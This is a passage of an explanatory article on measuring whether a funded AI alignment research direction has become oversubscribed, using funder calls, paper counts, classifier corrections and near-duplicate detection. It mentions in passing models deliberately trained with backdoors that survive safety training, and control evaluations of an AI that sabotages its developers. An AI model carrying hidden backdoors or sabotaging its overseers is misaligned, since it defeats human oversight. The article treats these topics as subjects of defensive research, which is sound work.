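# Early indicators that a funded alignment direction has become oversubscribed

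## What it means for a research direction to be oversubscribed

A research direction is oversubscribed when the field would learn less from another project on it than from spending the same money on a neglected topic. This can happen in AI alignment, which is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend and to stay under human control. Governments, foundations and companies fund part of this work through calls for proposals, which usually name the topics the funder wants studied. Naming a topic is meant to attract researchers, but it can attract too many. Funders would like to notice this while they can still change the next call.

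A *direction* is a line of research with a shared problem and a shared method. One example is training sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into rarely active parts that a person can sometimes interpret. A *programme* is a funder's dated call or grant scheme that names one or more directions. A direction is *oversubscribed* when one more project in it would probably add less than the same money would elsewhere.

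### Too many applicants, or too many projects

Grant-makers commonly use "oversubscribed" in a different sense, to describe a funding call with more applicants than it can fund. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened one such call, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's February 2026 announcement of the results, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. By then, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million.

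These figures show that money was scarce, but not whether any one topic was crowded, because the announcement does not break the applications down by topic. The published totals would be the same whether applicants had spread evenly over twenty directions, with about 40 proposals each, or half of them had chosen the same direction, giving it 400. The assessment would not have shown whether a topic was crowded either. AISI judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and a reviewer can assess all of these one proposal at a time, without counting how many others address the same question.

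The pool may have leaned away from crowded directions. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the introduction to its research agenda, the institute wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. One grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Rejecting a dozen applicants for every one funded does not mean that this direction is crowded.

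Other programmes show the same gap between the two meanings. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the small-grants scheme funded 42 of 654 applications. Its organiser told unsuccessful applicants that many good ideas were rejected because there was too little money or too little time to evaluate them. Staff at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest funder in AI safety, expected to move around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. Yet in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* they report many critical gaps for which they have had no good applications. A field can have plenty of money and applicants while some of its directions have no competent applicants.

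### The value of one more team

How researchers should divide themselves among problems is an old question. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) traces it from the philosopher Charles Peirce to later models by Kitcher, Strevens, and Kleinberg and Oren. A very simple model can make the definition of oversubscription exact.

Suppose that several teams attack one problem, that each has the same chance p of solving it, and that one team's failure carries no information about another's chances. All of the first m teams fail with probability (1 − p)^m. Team number m makes a difference only if the m − 1 teams before it fail and it succeeds, so it adds

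p(1 − p)^(m − 1)

to the chance that somebody solves the problem. With p = 0.2 the first team adds 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the third 12.8. The seventh adds 5.2 and the eighth 4.2. Now let there be a second, harder problem of equal worth that nobody is working on, where a team would have a chance of only 0.05. A first team there adds 5 points. The seventh team on the easier problem is still (just) well placed, and the eighth would do more good on the harder one. The easier direction becomes oversubscribed at the eighth team, although that team has as good a chance of success as the first one had.

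By the same arithmetic, ten teams on the easier problem solve 0.89 problems on average, and moving three of them to the harder one raises the figure to 0.93. The loss from crowding is real but modest, and a funder should weigh it against the harm of a false alarm. The number of teams is also a poor guide by itself. If p were 0.5, the fifth team would add only 3.1 percentage points, so an easy problem can become crowded with fewer teams than a hard one.

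The model assumes that the two problems are equally valuable, that teams cost the same, and that a second solution is worth nothing. It also leaves out time. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* points out that society may gain when many scientists join a race and finish it quickly, but may lose when the race draws too much effort from other work. Suppose one team alone would need eight years on average, with a breakthrough equally likely in any month. Seven teams would then need a little under fourteen months on average and eight would need twelve, so the eighth team saves about seven weeks. Whether that makes it worth funding the eighth team depends on how urgent the problem is.

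Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because projects in the same direction share a method by definition. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists who share problems, data, methods and collaborators become less independent, so each further agreement among them is weaker confirmation. The effect on the formula is large. Suppose there is an even chance that the shared method cannot solve the problem at all, and each team has a 40 per cent chance of success if it can. The first team still adds 20 percentage points, but the fourth adds only 4.3, by which point the direction is already oversubscribed.

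Another reason for decline, described by Duede and Evans, is that researchers rationally apply a method to its best cases first. Their example is symbolic AI, in which researchers programmed computers with explicit rules. Its early success at chess and theorem-proving drew interest and funding away from neural networks, and the approach then ran short of problems that suited it. In terms of the model, p itself falls as the direction grows.

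### The critical-mass objection

Early teams may raise each other's chances of success by writing software, building benchmarks, training students and learning to referee papers. The argument so far leaves this out because it treats teams as rivals for a fixed prize. If early teams do help each other, a surge (a rapid rise in the number of projects or papers) may be what a young direction needs, and a funder who was scared off by it would do harm.

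Duede and Evans also supply part of the case for this objection. They argue that scientists could not evaluate each other's work, or have grounds to trust it, without some agreement on data, methods and standards of proof. Alignment research provides another example in its work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that researchers deliberately train into a model to see whether safety methods can find them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the research areas in its technical safety call of that year, describes how some groups built backdoors that survived safety training and others responded with ways to detect or remove them. The foundation credits this exchange with substantial progress, and the groups working on detection and removal could hardly have made it without the groups building backdoors.

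The model can account for the objection if a lone team has a 2 per cent chance of success and each additional team, up to the fifth team, raises every team's chance by 2 percentage points, to a maximum of 10 per cent. The last column below shows the result beside the two earlier cases. The benchmark is still the 5 percentage points that a first team would add on the neglected problem.

| Team number | Independent teams | Shared method that may not work | Teams that help each other |
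|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

*Percentage points that each team adds to the chance of a solution.*

A funder who looked only at the first team in the last column would close the direction, which would be a mistake because the fifth team is the most valuable. The eighth team still falls below the benchmark, so the definition holds even though the objection changes the shape of the curve. But the objection does mean that a funder can't infer oversubscription from growth alone, because growth from three teams to five looks the same from outside in all three columns.

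The better test is whether later teams use what earlier teams made, but this test also has a limit. Open Philanthropy's guide mentions one small network that researchers reverse-engineered in detail. More and more follow-on work appeared, and the network became a useful test bed for new methods. The foundation then thought it reasonable to worry that methods would become too closely fitted to this network and others like it, and asked for work on a wider range of networks.

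### Why every indicator is a proxy

Funders cannot observe the quantity in the table because they do not know the chance p for either the crowded or the neglected problem, or the relative value of solving each. They also see only one outcome. If the third team solves the problem, nobody learns what the eighth would have added. If all eight fail, the failure alone does not show whether the problem was hard or the method was bad.

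Funders therefore rely on judgement. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes fellowship work at the foundation, which includes writing up possible grants in terms of their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness is an informal stand-in for a low m, and tractability for a high p.

Measurable indicators are proxies for parts of the same formula. A topic's share of applications or papers tracks m, but m looks larger than it is when researchers use the funder's terms to relabel work they would have done anyway. Near-duplicate projects are a sign that teams are not independent. Falling novelty per paper suggests that the increments are shrinking, and citation patterns can help show whether teams build on each other's work or all draw on the same few results. Each indicator can also change for reasons unrelated to marginal value.

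### The order in which evidence appears

A project leaves traces in a fairly fixed order: an expression of interest, a full application, a grant, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), an accepted paper and finally citations. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives a planned calendar for the early steps, and Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) gives target times. The table uses the usual length of a funded project as the delay before a preprint. The last two delays are rough estimates.

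| Evidence | Delay after the previous step | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Six weeks from opening to deadline (UK AISI) | The funder's staff |
| Full application | Five weeks (UK AISI) | Staff, reviewers and partner funders |
| Grant | Three to five weeks (UK AISI); about two months (Open Philanthropy) | Everyone, once the funder announces it |
| Preprint | Six months to two years | Everyone |
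| Accepted paper | Three to five months | Everyone |
| Citations | A few months for the first, a year or more for a pattern | Everyone |

Funders decide later than planned, or at least publish their grants after the planned decision dates. AISI meant to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025, and the public list of grants followed in February 2026. Other funders set similar targets. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call on AI policy, Astralis Foundation promises a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

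A funder can therefore see that a topic is crowded much earlier than anyone else. A team that applied to AISI in September 2025 and won a one-year grant would finish around the beginning of 2027, and its citations would be unlikely to show a pattern before 2028. AISI's staff could have counted the applications on that topic in the seven days between the deadline and the shortlist, though they would have had to work quickly.

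Early evidence is also thin. An expression of interest for Open Philanthropy's call ran to 300 words, and the call's original text, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), urged people to have a low bar for sending one and allowed them to send several. The number received therefore reflects curiosity as well as commitment. It also covers only people who apply. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, so a direction could fill up with money awarded without an application. Research inside AI companies needs no application, and outsiders may first learn of it from a preprint.

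### How a call shapes its own evidence

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call shows how a funder's wording can affect application counts. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It starred eight favourites, including control evaluations, which test whether an AI that was trying to sabotage its developers would succeed, and put a dagger on three areas where it would set a high bar. It asked applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose a starred one. A rise in a starred area's share of applications would therefore partly reflect these instructions. Open Philanthropy also cautioned that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking.

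Open Philanthropy put daggers on three areas: more transparent model architectures, conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. For the first two, it cited an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". For the moonshots, it said that research had not made clear progress, particularly on methods cheap enough to compete with current ones. It added that in all three areas it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misdirected ones. It did not cite crowding for any of them, so the daggers are not evidence that it considered these directions oversubscribed.

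The remark about appeal comes close to describing oversubscription, since it suggests that a topic attracts more people than its prospects justify. But the foundation gave no count of projects, and a topic can be intractable however many teams work on it. The guide justifies the moonshots area on the opposite grounds, that little effort had so far gone into aligning superintelligent systems. The clearest comment on concentration is about sparse autoencoders, in an area not marked with a dagger.

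A marked-up list is a snapshot, and so is a single round of applications. To see a topic's share rise, a funder needs at least two rounds with comparable wording. The Alignment Project looked likely to provide them. AISI announced in February that applications for the next round would open in the summer, and in March 2026 UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still expected a summer reopening. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The project has therefore had only one round, so there is no trend to measure. AISI can still compare topics within that round, or compare its applications with the papers researchers were publishing at the time.

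## Counting a topic's share of applications and papers

The most direct way to look for crowding is to calculate each topic's share of applications or recent papers. In either case, the analyst chooses a pool of items, writes a list of topics, assigns each item to a topic, checks a sample of the assignments by hand, and reports each topic's share beside its count. These steps are easy, but a careless choice at any of them can make a topic appear to surge when it hasn't, or hide a real surge.

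### Choosing the pool

In a UK AISI funding round, a topic could have different shares of the first-stage applications, the shortlist and the grants. The applications are the best pool for measuring crowding, because the shortlist and grants also reflect what staff and reviewers liked. Comparing the shares is still useful, because if a topic had a fifth of the applications but a twentieth of the grants, reviewers would already have selected against it and the next call would need less correction.

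The pool of papers can be conference proceedings, preprints or both. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used the proceedings of twelve conferences and left out preprints. They reasoned that preprints have not passed peer review, and that many reappear as conference papers and would be counted twice. Matching titles removes most of the duplicates. The lack of peer review matters less to a funder worried about crowding, since a weak paper can take up as much of a researcher's year as a good one. Preprints also appear months earlier than conference papers.

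The choice of pool also sets the denominator, which can reverse the trend. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2020, 19 of the 34 safety papers were about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) or closely related work. In 2025, 417 of 1,282 were. The topic's share of safety papers fell from 56 to 33 per cent, but its share of all accepted papers rose almost eightfold, from 0.27 to 2.1 per cent.

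An alignment funder will usually want the first of these shares, because it would otherwise spend the money on another alignment topic. The share of all papers shows whether a topic is drawing people from the rest of machine learning, which may be what the funder hoped for.

### Freezing the list of topics

The funder should write its list of topics before the programme opens and not change it afterwards. The research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, plus a category for everything else, could have been used to count applications in that round and any later one.

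An analyst who writes the list of topics after reading the applications will tend to divide the busiest topics most finely, because they offer the most differences to notice. Forty proposals on sparse autoencoders may then become four topics of ten proposals each, none of which looks crowded. An analyst who already suspects crowding can instead merge neighbouring topics until one looks large. Both errors can happen without dishonesty, and fixing the list before reading the applications guards against them.

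An annual review of technical AI safety research shows how much a list of topics can change when it isn't held fixed. *Methodology*, which describes how the 2025 edition was made, calls that edition's taxonomy "specific to this year". The reviewers had replaced the main division, between controlling models and understanding them, with one between black-box and white-box methods, and had split and merged many of the smaller headings. The edition had about 800 links, up from 300 the year before. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, which would have raised the total to only 360, so most of the increase must have come from a more thorough search, as they partly acknowledge. The review is still useful as a reader's guide, but the number of links under each heading can't be compared across years to measure a topic's growth.

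Freezing has a cost, because research moves on and an old list fits it less and less well. A few rules keep the series usable:

- If a topic splits, keep it as a parent and record the branches beneath it. Sparse autoencoders can have a code of their own under interpretability, whose share then continues unbroken.
- If two topics merge, add their past items together and count anything that was in both only once.
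- If a new topic appears, leave it in the "other" category until the next planned revision. Once "other" holds more than about a tenth of the pool, a revision is due.
- After a revision, classify the earlier rounds again under the new list. If that is too much work, classify at least the latest round under both lists, to show how much of any change comes from the list itself.

A topic should be defined by its problem and method, because names change. Researchers who once wrote about reward modelling now mostly write about reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the topic were defined by the older name, work on it would appear to have stopped when it had continued under the new one.

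### Assigning items to topics

Keyword searches are easy to run and repeat, but they can return unrelated papers because words have several meanings. Silva points out that "alignment" can refer to lining up images and "bias" to a statistical property. A history of AI safety compiled in 2026 had the same problem when counting preprints on arXiv, the main repository for computer science papers. Its first search for interpretability included the word on its own, which matched almost all of general machine learning. Removing the word cut the count severalfold. Keyword counts are particularly risky after a call for proposals, when applicants have a reason to use the funder's vocabulary.

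Text clustering needs no list, because software groups documents that use similar language. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, applied a related technique, topic modelling, to 494,311 AI papers. The model treats each paper as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The researchers still had to choose the number of topics, settling on 150 after trying seven values between 50 and 500, and they named each topic by hand. They found that inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and then rose, and they tentatively attribute the rise to deep learning overshadowing other work.

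Clustering can show concentration over a long period, but it is a poor basis for a fixed list of topics. If the analyst refits the clusters each year, a topic from last year may disappear. Clusters can also be too coarse. Some clusters of safety and ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) were too high-level for detailed analysis unless someone also read the papers. The annual reviewers also tried automated clustering and reported that it "wasn't very good". A funder would do better to cluster only the "other" category to find candidates for the next list.

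The most practical method is now to have a language model apply a written rubric to each title and abstract. The rubric needs both definitions and rules for awkward cases. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, has published a good example for AI safety as a whole. It includes robustness and explainability but excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning. It also excludes articles whose relevance is unclear, and a short impact assessment does not qualify an otherwise irrelevant article. Analysts tested successive drafts by using them to label articles, which is a good way to find vague definitions.

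Silva used the opposite rule for doubtful cases in a cheap first pass, which kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics. A second pass, with a much longer prompt, removed papers in which the concern was only a side note, and kept 2,182 of 3,172 candidate safety papers. The two passes cost about 81 per cent less than running the long prompt on every paper. Keeping doubtful papers at first makes sense because the second pass can remove a paper wrongly kept but can't recover one wrongly dropped.

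The method also works on proposals. For *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), GPT-4 sorted 8,642 education research proposals into practical, theoretical and balanced. After a second pass, 280 proposals, or about 3 per cent, were still unclear. These were difficult for people too. Two readers agreed on 232 of them (83 per cent) and eventually labelled 252.

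Each application or paper should count once in total. ETO's *Documentation* explains that its research almanac usually counts an article under its three highest-scoring academic subjects, which raises all three totals. This is reasonable for a reader browsing one subject, but the shares then add up to far more than 100 per cent. A funder can instead assign each application to one main topic or split it equally between two.

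### Checking the labels by hand

Classification errors can distort both a topic's measured share and its measured growth. Suppose that 40 of 800 applications, or 5 per cent, concern a topic. A classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly adds 3 per cent of the other 760, so it labels about 59 applications, or 7.4 per cent of the pool, as being on the topic. If the true number doubles to 80 in the next round of 800, the classifier's count rises to about 94. It overstates the topic's share in the first round, then shows growth of 59 per cent when the true figure is 100 per cent.

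An analyst who knows the error rates can undo this. If *r* is the fraction of true cases that the classifier finds, and *f* is the fraction of other items that it wrongly adds, then

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the first round this gives (0.0735 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.05, as it should. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It matters most for rare topics. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from content moderation. If one item in a thousand belongs to a category, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand makes about half of the detections wrong. According to the same paper, the correction goes wrong when the error rates come from a convenience sample. The checked items should be drawn from the pool being counted, with known chances of selection.

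False positives are easier to estimate than misses because they are all among the items the classifier flagged, so reading a sample of those is enough. Misses are spread among the unflagged items, and a random sample may contain few of them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which 13 per cent of job postings belonged to a category and the classifier missed 55 per cent of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. In the example above, where a topic has 5 per cent of applications and the classifier misses a tenth of them, a sample of 250 applications would contain one or two.

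A funder should therefore read most of the applications that the model assigned to a topic it is worried about. It should also read a large sample of those that only a keyword search or a second model would assign to the topic, and a smaller sample of the rest. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes how to combine these hand labels with the model's labels for the whole pool. The hand labels alone give an unbiased but imprecise estimate. Design-based supervised learning uses them to correct the model's labels, and it remains valid however biased those labels are, provided that every item had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists Python and R packages that do the calculation.

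Checking labels with a second model is useful, but it doesn't replace reading a random sample of papers. When Silva ran a model from a different family on a sample of papers, the two models put 85 per cent of them in the same group of topics. One author then read the papers on which the models disagreed about the labels behind the main findings, and agreed with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. As Silva acknowledges, this procedure can't find papers that both models mislabelled in the same way.

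### Summarising the shares in one number

A public tracker released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as safety research and assigned each of these to one of 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
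| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 0.080 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 0.039 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 0.016 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 0.015 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 0.007 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 0.005 |
| Eleven smaller topics | 267 | 11.5% | 0.002 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 100% | 0.164 |

*Safety papers in the tracker. For the eleven smaller topics, the last column adds up their separate squares.*

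The sum of the squared shares is a *concentration index*, which economists also use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. It would be 1 if every paper were on the same topic, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if papers were spread equally across all 17 topics. Here it is about 0.16. Its inverse, about 6, is the *effective number of topics*, which means safety research at these conferences is about as concentrated as if its papers were split equally among six topics.

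The index can distinguish the two possibilities that AISI's published totals left open. If 800 applications were spread evenly over twenty directions, the effective number would be 20. If one direction received 400 and the other nineteen split the rest evenly, the effective number would be 3.8.

But the index can fall when a small topic surges, so a funder needs the separate shares to see the surge. Interpretability contributes almost half of the tracker's 0.16, and the eleven smallest topics together contribute about one per cent. One of those eleven is control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It had nine papers. If it had gained a hundred more and nothing else had changed, it would have grown twelvefold, but the pool would have become more balanced, with the index falling to 0.15 and the effective number rising to 6.6.

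The index also depends on how finely the list divides the field. If the tracker had split interpretability into two equal topics, the effective number would have been 8 instead of 6, without any change in the research. Silva's 2,182 safety papers give an index of 0.20 and 4.9 effective topics when divided into 19 topics, but 0.24 and 4.1 when divided into seven broader groups. The index is therefore useful mainly for measuring changes under the same list, and the tracker's six effective topics and Silva's five don't show that one collection is more varied than the other.

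Even then, the analyst should calculate the index separately for each year or round, because three quarters of the tracker's safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so its overall figures mostly describe those two years. A low effective number is not a problem in itself, since some topics deserve more work than others.

### Why counts alone mislead

In a growing field, nearly every topic's count goes up. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, and the tracker's number of safety papers rose from 9 to 744. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a much broader definition of safety and a much larger pool of papers. It reports that annual output of safety research grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023, yet still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research.

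The 2026 history of the field has two series of arXiv preprint counts that show the same problem within safety research. One covers interpretability papers, using the narrower search, and the other covers safety papers in general.

| Year | Interpretability papers | Safety papers | Ratio | Growth in interpretability | Growth in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% | – | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% | 17% | 22% |
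| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% | 54% | 108% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% | 106% | 146% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% | 156% | 74% |

The interpretability count in the first column nearly quadrupled between 2021 and 2024, but safety research as a whole grew sixfold, so the ratio of interpretability to all safety research fell. In 2025 interpretability grew about twice as fast as the field, and the ratio rose for the first time. A funder who watched only the count might have worried before 2025 and would have missed the change that year, because the count rose every year.

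The ratio is not quite a share, however, because each series comes from its own search. The interpretability search looked for terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders", and the general search looked for phrases specific to safety. A paper on sparse autoencoders that never mentions safety would appear in the first series but perhaps not in the second. If every interpretability paper in 2024 was also in the safety series, but only about two thirds of those in 2025 were, the true share would have stayed at 12 per cent despite the apparent rise. That is plausible if the technique was spreading to researchers with no interest in safety. Matching the two lists paper by paper would show whether the true share rose.

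(The number 657 appears in both datasets by coincidence. In the tracker it is the number of interpretability papers accepted at three conferences over eight years, and here it is the number of preprints in 2025 alone.)

A funder should report the count as well, because a share can also mislead. The share of safety papers in Silva's interpretability group fell by two fifths while the group grew from 19 papers to 417. In the model of competing teams, the value of the next team falls as more teams work on the problem, even if the topic's share is falling. The share is useful for comparing the topic with the alternatives.

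### Why the datasets disagree

The tracker and Silva's study should produce similar results, since both use language models from the DeepSeek family to classify titles and abstracts from overlapping conferences. Where they cover the same conferences, their pools are almost identical, with 3,669 papers each in 2020 and 6,619 each in 2023. Their estimates of how much safety research there is are also close.

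| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share of accepted papers | Silva: safety papers | Silva: share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

*Silva's counts are higher because they cover ten conferences instead of three.*

The two datasets nevertheless give opposite histories of interpretability. In Silva's, its share of safety research starts above half and declines. In the tracker, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) is the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtakes it in 2023. A funder would therefore see interpretability falling or rising relative to other topics, depending on the dataset.

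Definitions explain part of the difference. Silva counts robustness research as safety only when it concerns language models or agents, and puts robustness research on narrow image models in a separate reliability class. Much robustness research in 2020 concerned image classifiers, so this rule removes interpretability's main competitor for share of safety papers in the early years. Silva also counts interpretability work on toy models if it yields general insight into how models reason. The tracker has a reliability class too, but it evidently kept more robustness work within safety, since it counts 298 such papers at three conferences and Silva counts 127 at ten.

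Some of that gap also comes from how the two sources separate robustness from red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The tracker has 286 red-teaming papers and Silva's data has 422. The combined totals for red-teaming and robustness are much closer, at 584 and 549, although the sources cover different years and conferences. A funder who is unsure where to divide two topics should also look at their combined share.

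The early samples are also tiny. The tracker has 26 safety papers for 2020, 31 for 2021 and 48 for 2022, spread over 17 topics, so a few borderline classifications can change which topic leads. In Silva's 2020 data, moving five papers out of interpretability would lower its share from 56 to 41 per cent. Silva marks any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable, which is a sensible minimum even before calculating a confidence interval. Interpretability's fall from 56 per cent and robustness's lead in the tracker both start from such years, so neither is a sound baseline for an alarm.

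The boundary of the whole field can shift much further. Silva matched 4,317 papers with those in Roytburg and Miller's dataset, which they built using a list of 114 safety keywords and then a language model. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, Silva's first pass classed only 27 per cent as safety, 31 per cent as reliability and 32 per cent as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller used an older, broader definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and all explainability. ETO's definition is also broad, and its *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters. Interpretability's share of such a field would not be comparable with its share of a more narrowly defined one.

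An analyst can use any of these definitions but cannot join a series based on one to a series based on another. A funder should choose the definition closest to what it would pay for and apply it to every year, then repeat the calculation with a second definition. If a topic's share rises under both, the rise is probably real. Interpretability fails this test because its share in Silva's data fell from 40 per cent in 2020–2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, even with the small early years pooled with later ones. The only finding common to the two datasets is that interpretability is the largest topic over their whole periods.

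### What a funder's own grants leave out

A funder's own records are the easiest to count, but they may cover little of a topic. The tracker has the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and about 150 of them (16 per cent) have a link to one of the safety organisations or funders on its list. In 2019 the figure was 5 of 9. The number of linked papers has grown, but most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers without such links. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of safety papers far more often than any other philanthropic funder, but in only 120 of about 2,300 papers across all years.

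These figures are somewhat low because the search looked only for a fixed list of organisations, and only on the first page of each paper and at the start of its acknowledgements. The tracker's makers estimate that it missed around a tenth of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 16 per cent figure to perhaps 17 or 18.

Suppose a topic accounts for 10 per cent of the linked papers and 30 per cent of the rest. Its share of the whole field is 27 per cent, but a funder that looked only at the linked papers would think it neglected. Grant records can also make a busy topic look neglected. The 2026 history lists about $764 million in individual grants, with only about $1 million of it labelled as interpretability, although interpretability was one of the busiest topics in the field, with hundreds of preprints a year. The true amount is higher, because general grants to organisations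 that also do interpretability do not carry the label.

Counting conference papers corrects for this but leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts. Control has nine papers in the tracker and two in Silva's data, and model organisms (models that researchers give a flaw in order to study it) have five in the tracker and three in Silva's data. Much of the work on such topics appears outside conferences, so low conference counts are weak evidence that a topic is neglected.

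Wider searches also have gaps. The annual reviewers searched preprints, forum posts and the output of about 120 researchers, and still found that their automated filter made systematic omissions. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes starting with about 350 papers and collecting some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. The resulting database of nearly 4,000 papers is biased towards the starting set, as its compiler says, and has few blog posts. This method would easily miss a new direction whose papers do not yet cite the established ones, which is a serious weakness in an early-warning system.

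Rejected papers are the hardest to count, and they matter most when a topic is crowded. The three conferences in the tracker accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions. Suppose a topic makes up 40 per cent of submissions, and reviewers who are tired of it accept 20 per cent of its papers and 30 per cent of the others. Its share of accepted papers will be only 31 per cent, so counting only accepted papers would understate the crowding. ICLR leaves rejected submissions public, so an analyst can compare a topic's share of submissions with its share of accepted papers there. A funder can make the same comparison using its own unsuccessful applications.

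## Finding near-duplicate projects

Forty applications on one topic could be forty different projects, or ten projects each proposed by four teams. The topic's share of the round is the same either way, but teams that ask the same question in the same way tend to succeed or fail together, so the fortieth application is probably worth much less in the second case. A funder can check for this by searching for *near-duplicates*, which are projects that ask the same question with the same method on the same kind of system and aren't planned replications.

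### Three ways to compare proposals

The simplest method is to search for shared word sequences. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system for checking how new a paper is. It uses a language model to find overlapping passages of 30 or more words, copied or paraphrased, then checks each passage against both source texts in case the model misquoted them. This catches copied text and resubmissions, but it will usually miss two teams who had the same idea independently, because they are unlikely to describe it in the same words.

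A second method compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. This catches proposals on the same subject even when the wording differs. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) applied it to proposals for instrument time at Oak Ridge National Laboratory's neutron source. The closest matches included a resubmission and a pair on the same topic from different investigators, which have very different implications for a funder. Embeddings also capture meaning only roughly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, 2026) compared texts from 18 language models and found that embedding similarity agreed less well with people's judgements of meaning than sentence-by-sentence matching did.

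Structured comparison breaks each proposal into its question, method, system and outcome, then compares the proposals on each part separately. Medical researchers do this with a standard list of population, intervention, comparator, outcome and study design. For AI research, *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a similar list of problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

Suppose a team proposes to train sparse autoencoders on an open chat model and test whether the resulting features show when the model is lying. The table gives the likely result of comparing this proposal with five others.

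| Other proposal | Shared passages | Embedding similarity | Structured comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same project, resubmitted with light edits | Many | Very high | Same on all four points |
| The same project from an unconnected team | Few or none | High | Same on all four points |
| Same question and model, with simple classifiers instead of autoencoders | Few or none | High | Different method |
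| Autoencoders on the same model, to find backdoors | Few or none | High | Different question and outcome |
| An unrelated project with a copied background section | Many | Low to moderate | Different on most points |

Only the unconnected team's project is evidence of crowding. A search for shared passages would miss it, and an embedding score could not reliably distinguish it from the projects with a different method or question.

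### A cheap filter, then careful reading

Structured comparison is the most reliable of these methods, but a round of 800 applications, about as many as AISI received, contains 800 × 799 / 2 = 319,600 pairs. Ding and colleagues estimate that a human review costs about $55, and that a language model can compare two short proposals for about half a cent. At those prices, comparing every pair would cost about $17.5 million with human reviewers and $1,500 with a language model. Longer applications would cost more to compare, but a large funder could still afford the language model.

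Errors are a bigger obstacle than cost. A method that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a thousand will produce about 320 false matches. If the round contained 40 real near-duplicate pairs and the method found them all, only one match in nine would be right. A cheap filter helps by removing most of the unrelated pairs before a slower method can make mistakes on them. A sensible order is:

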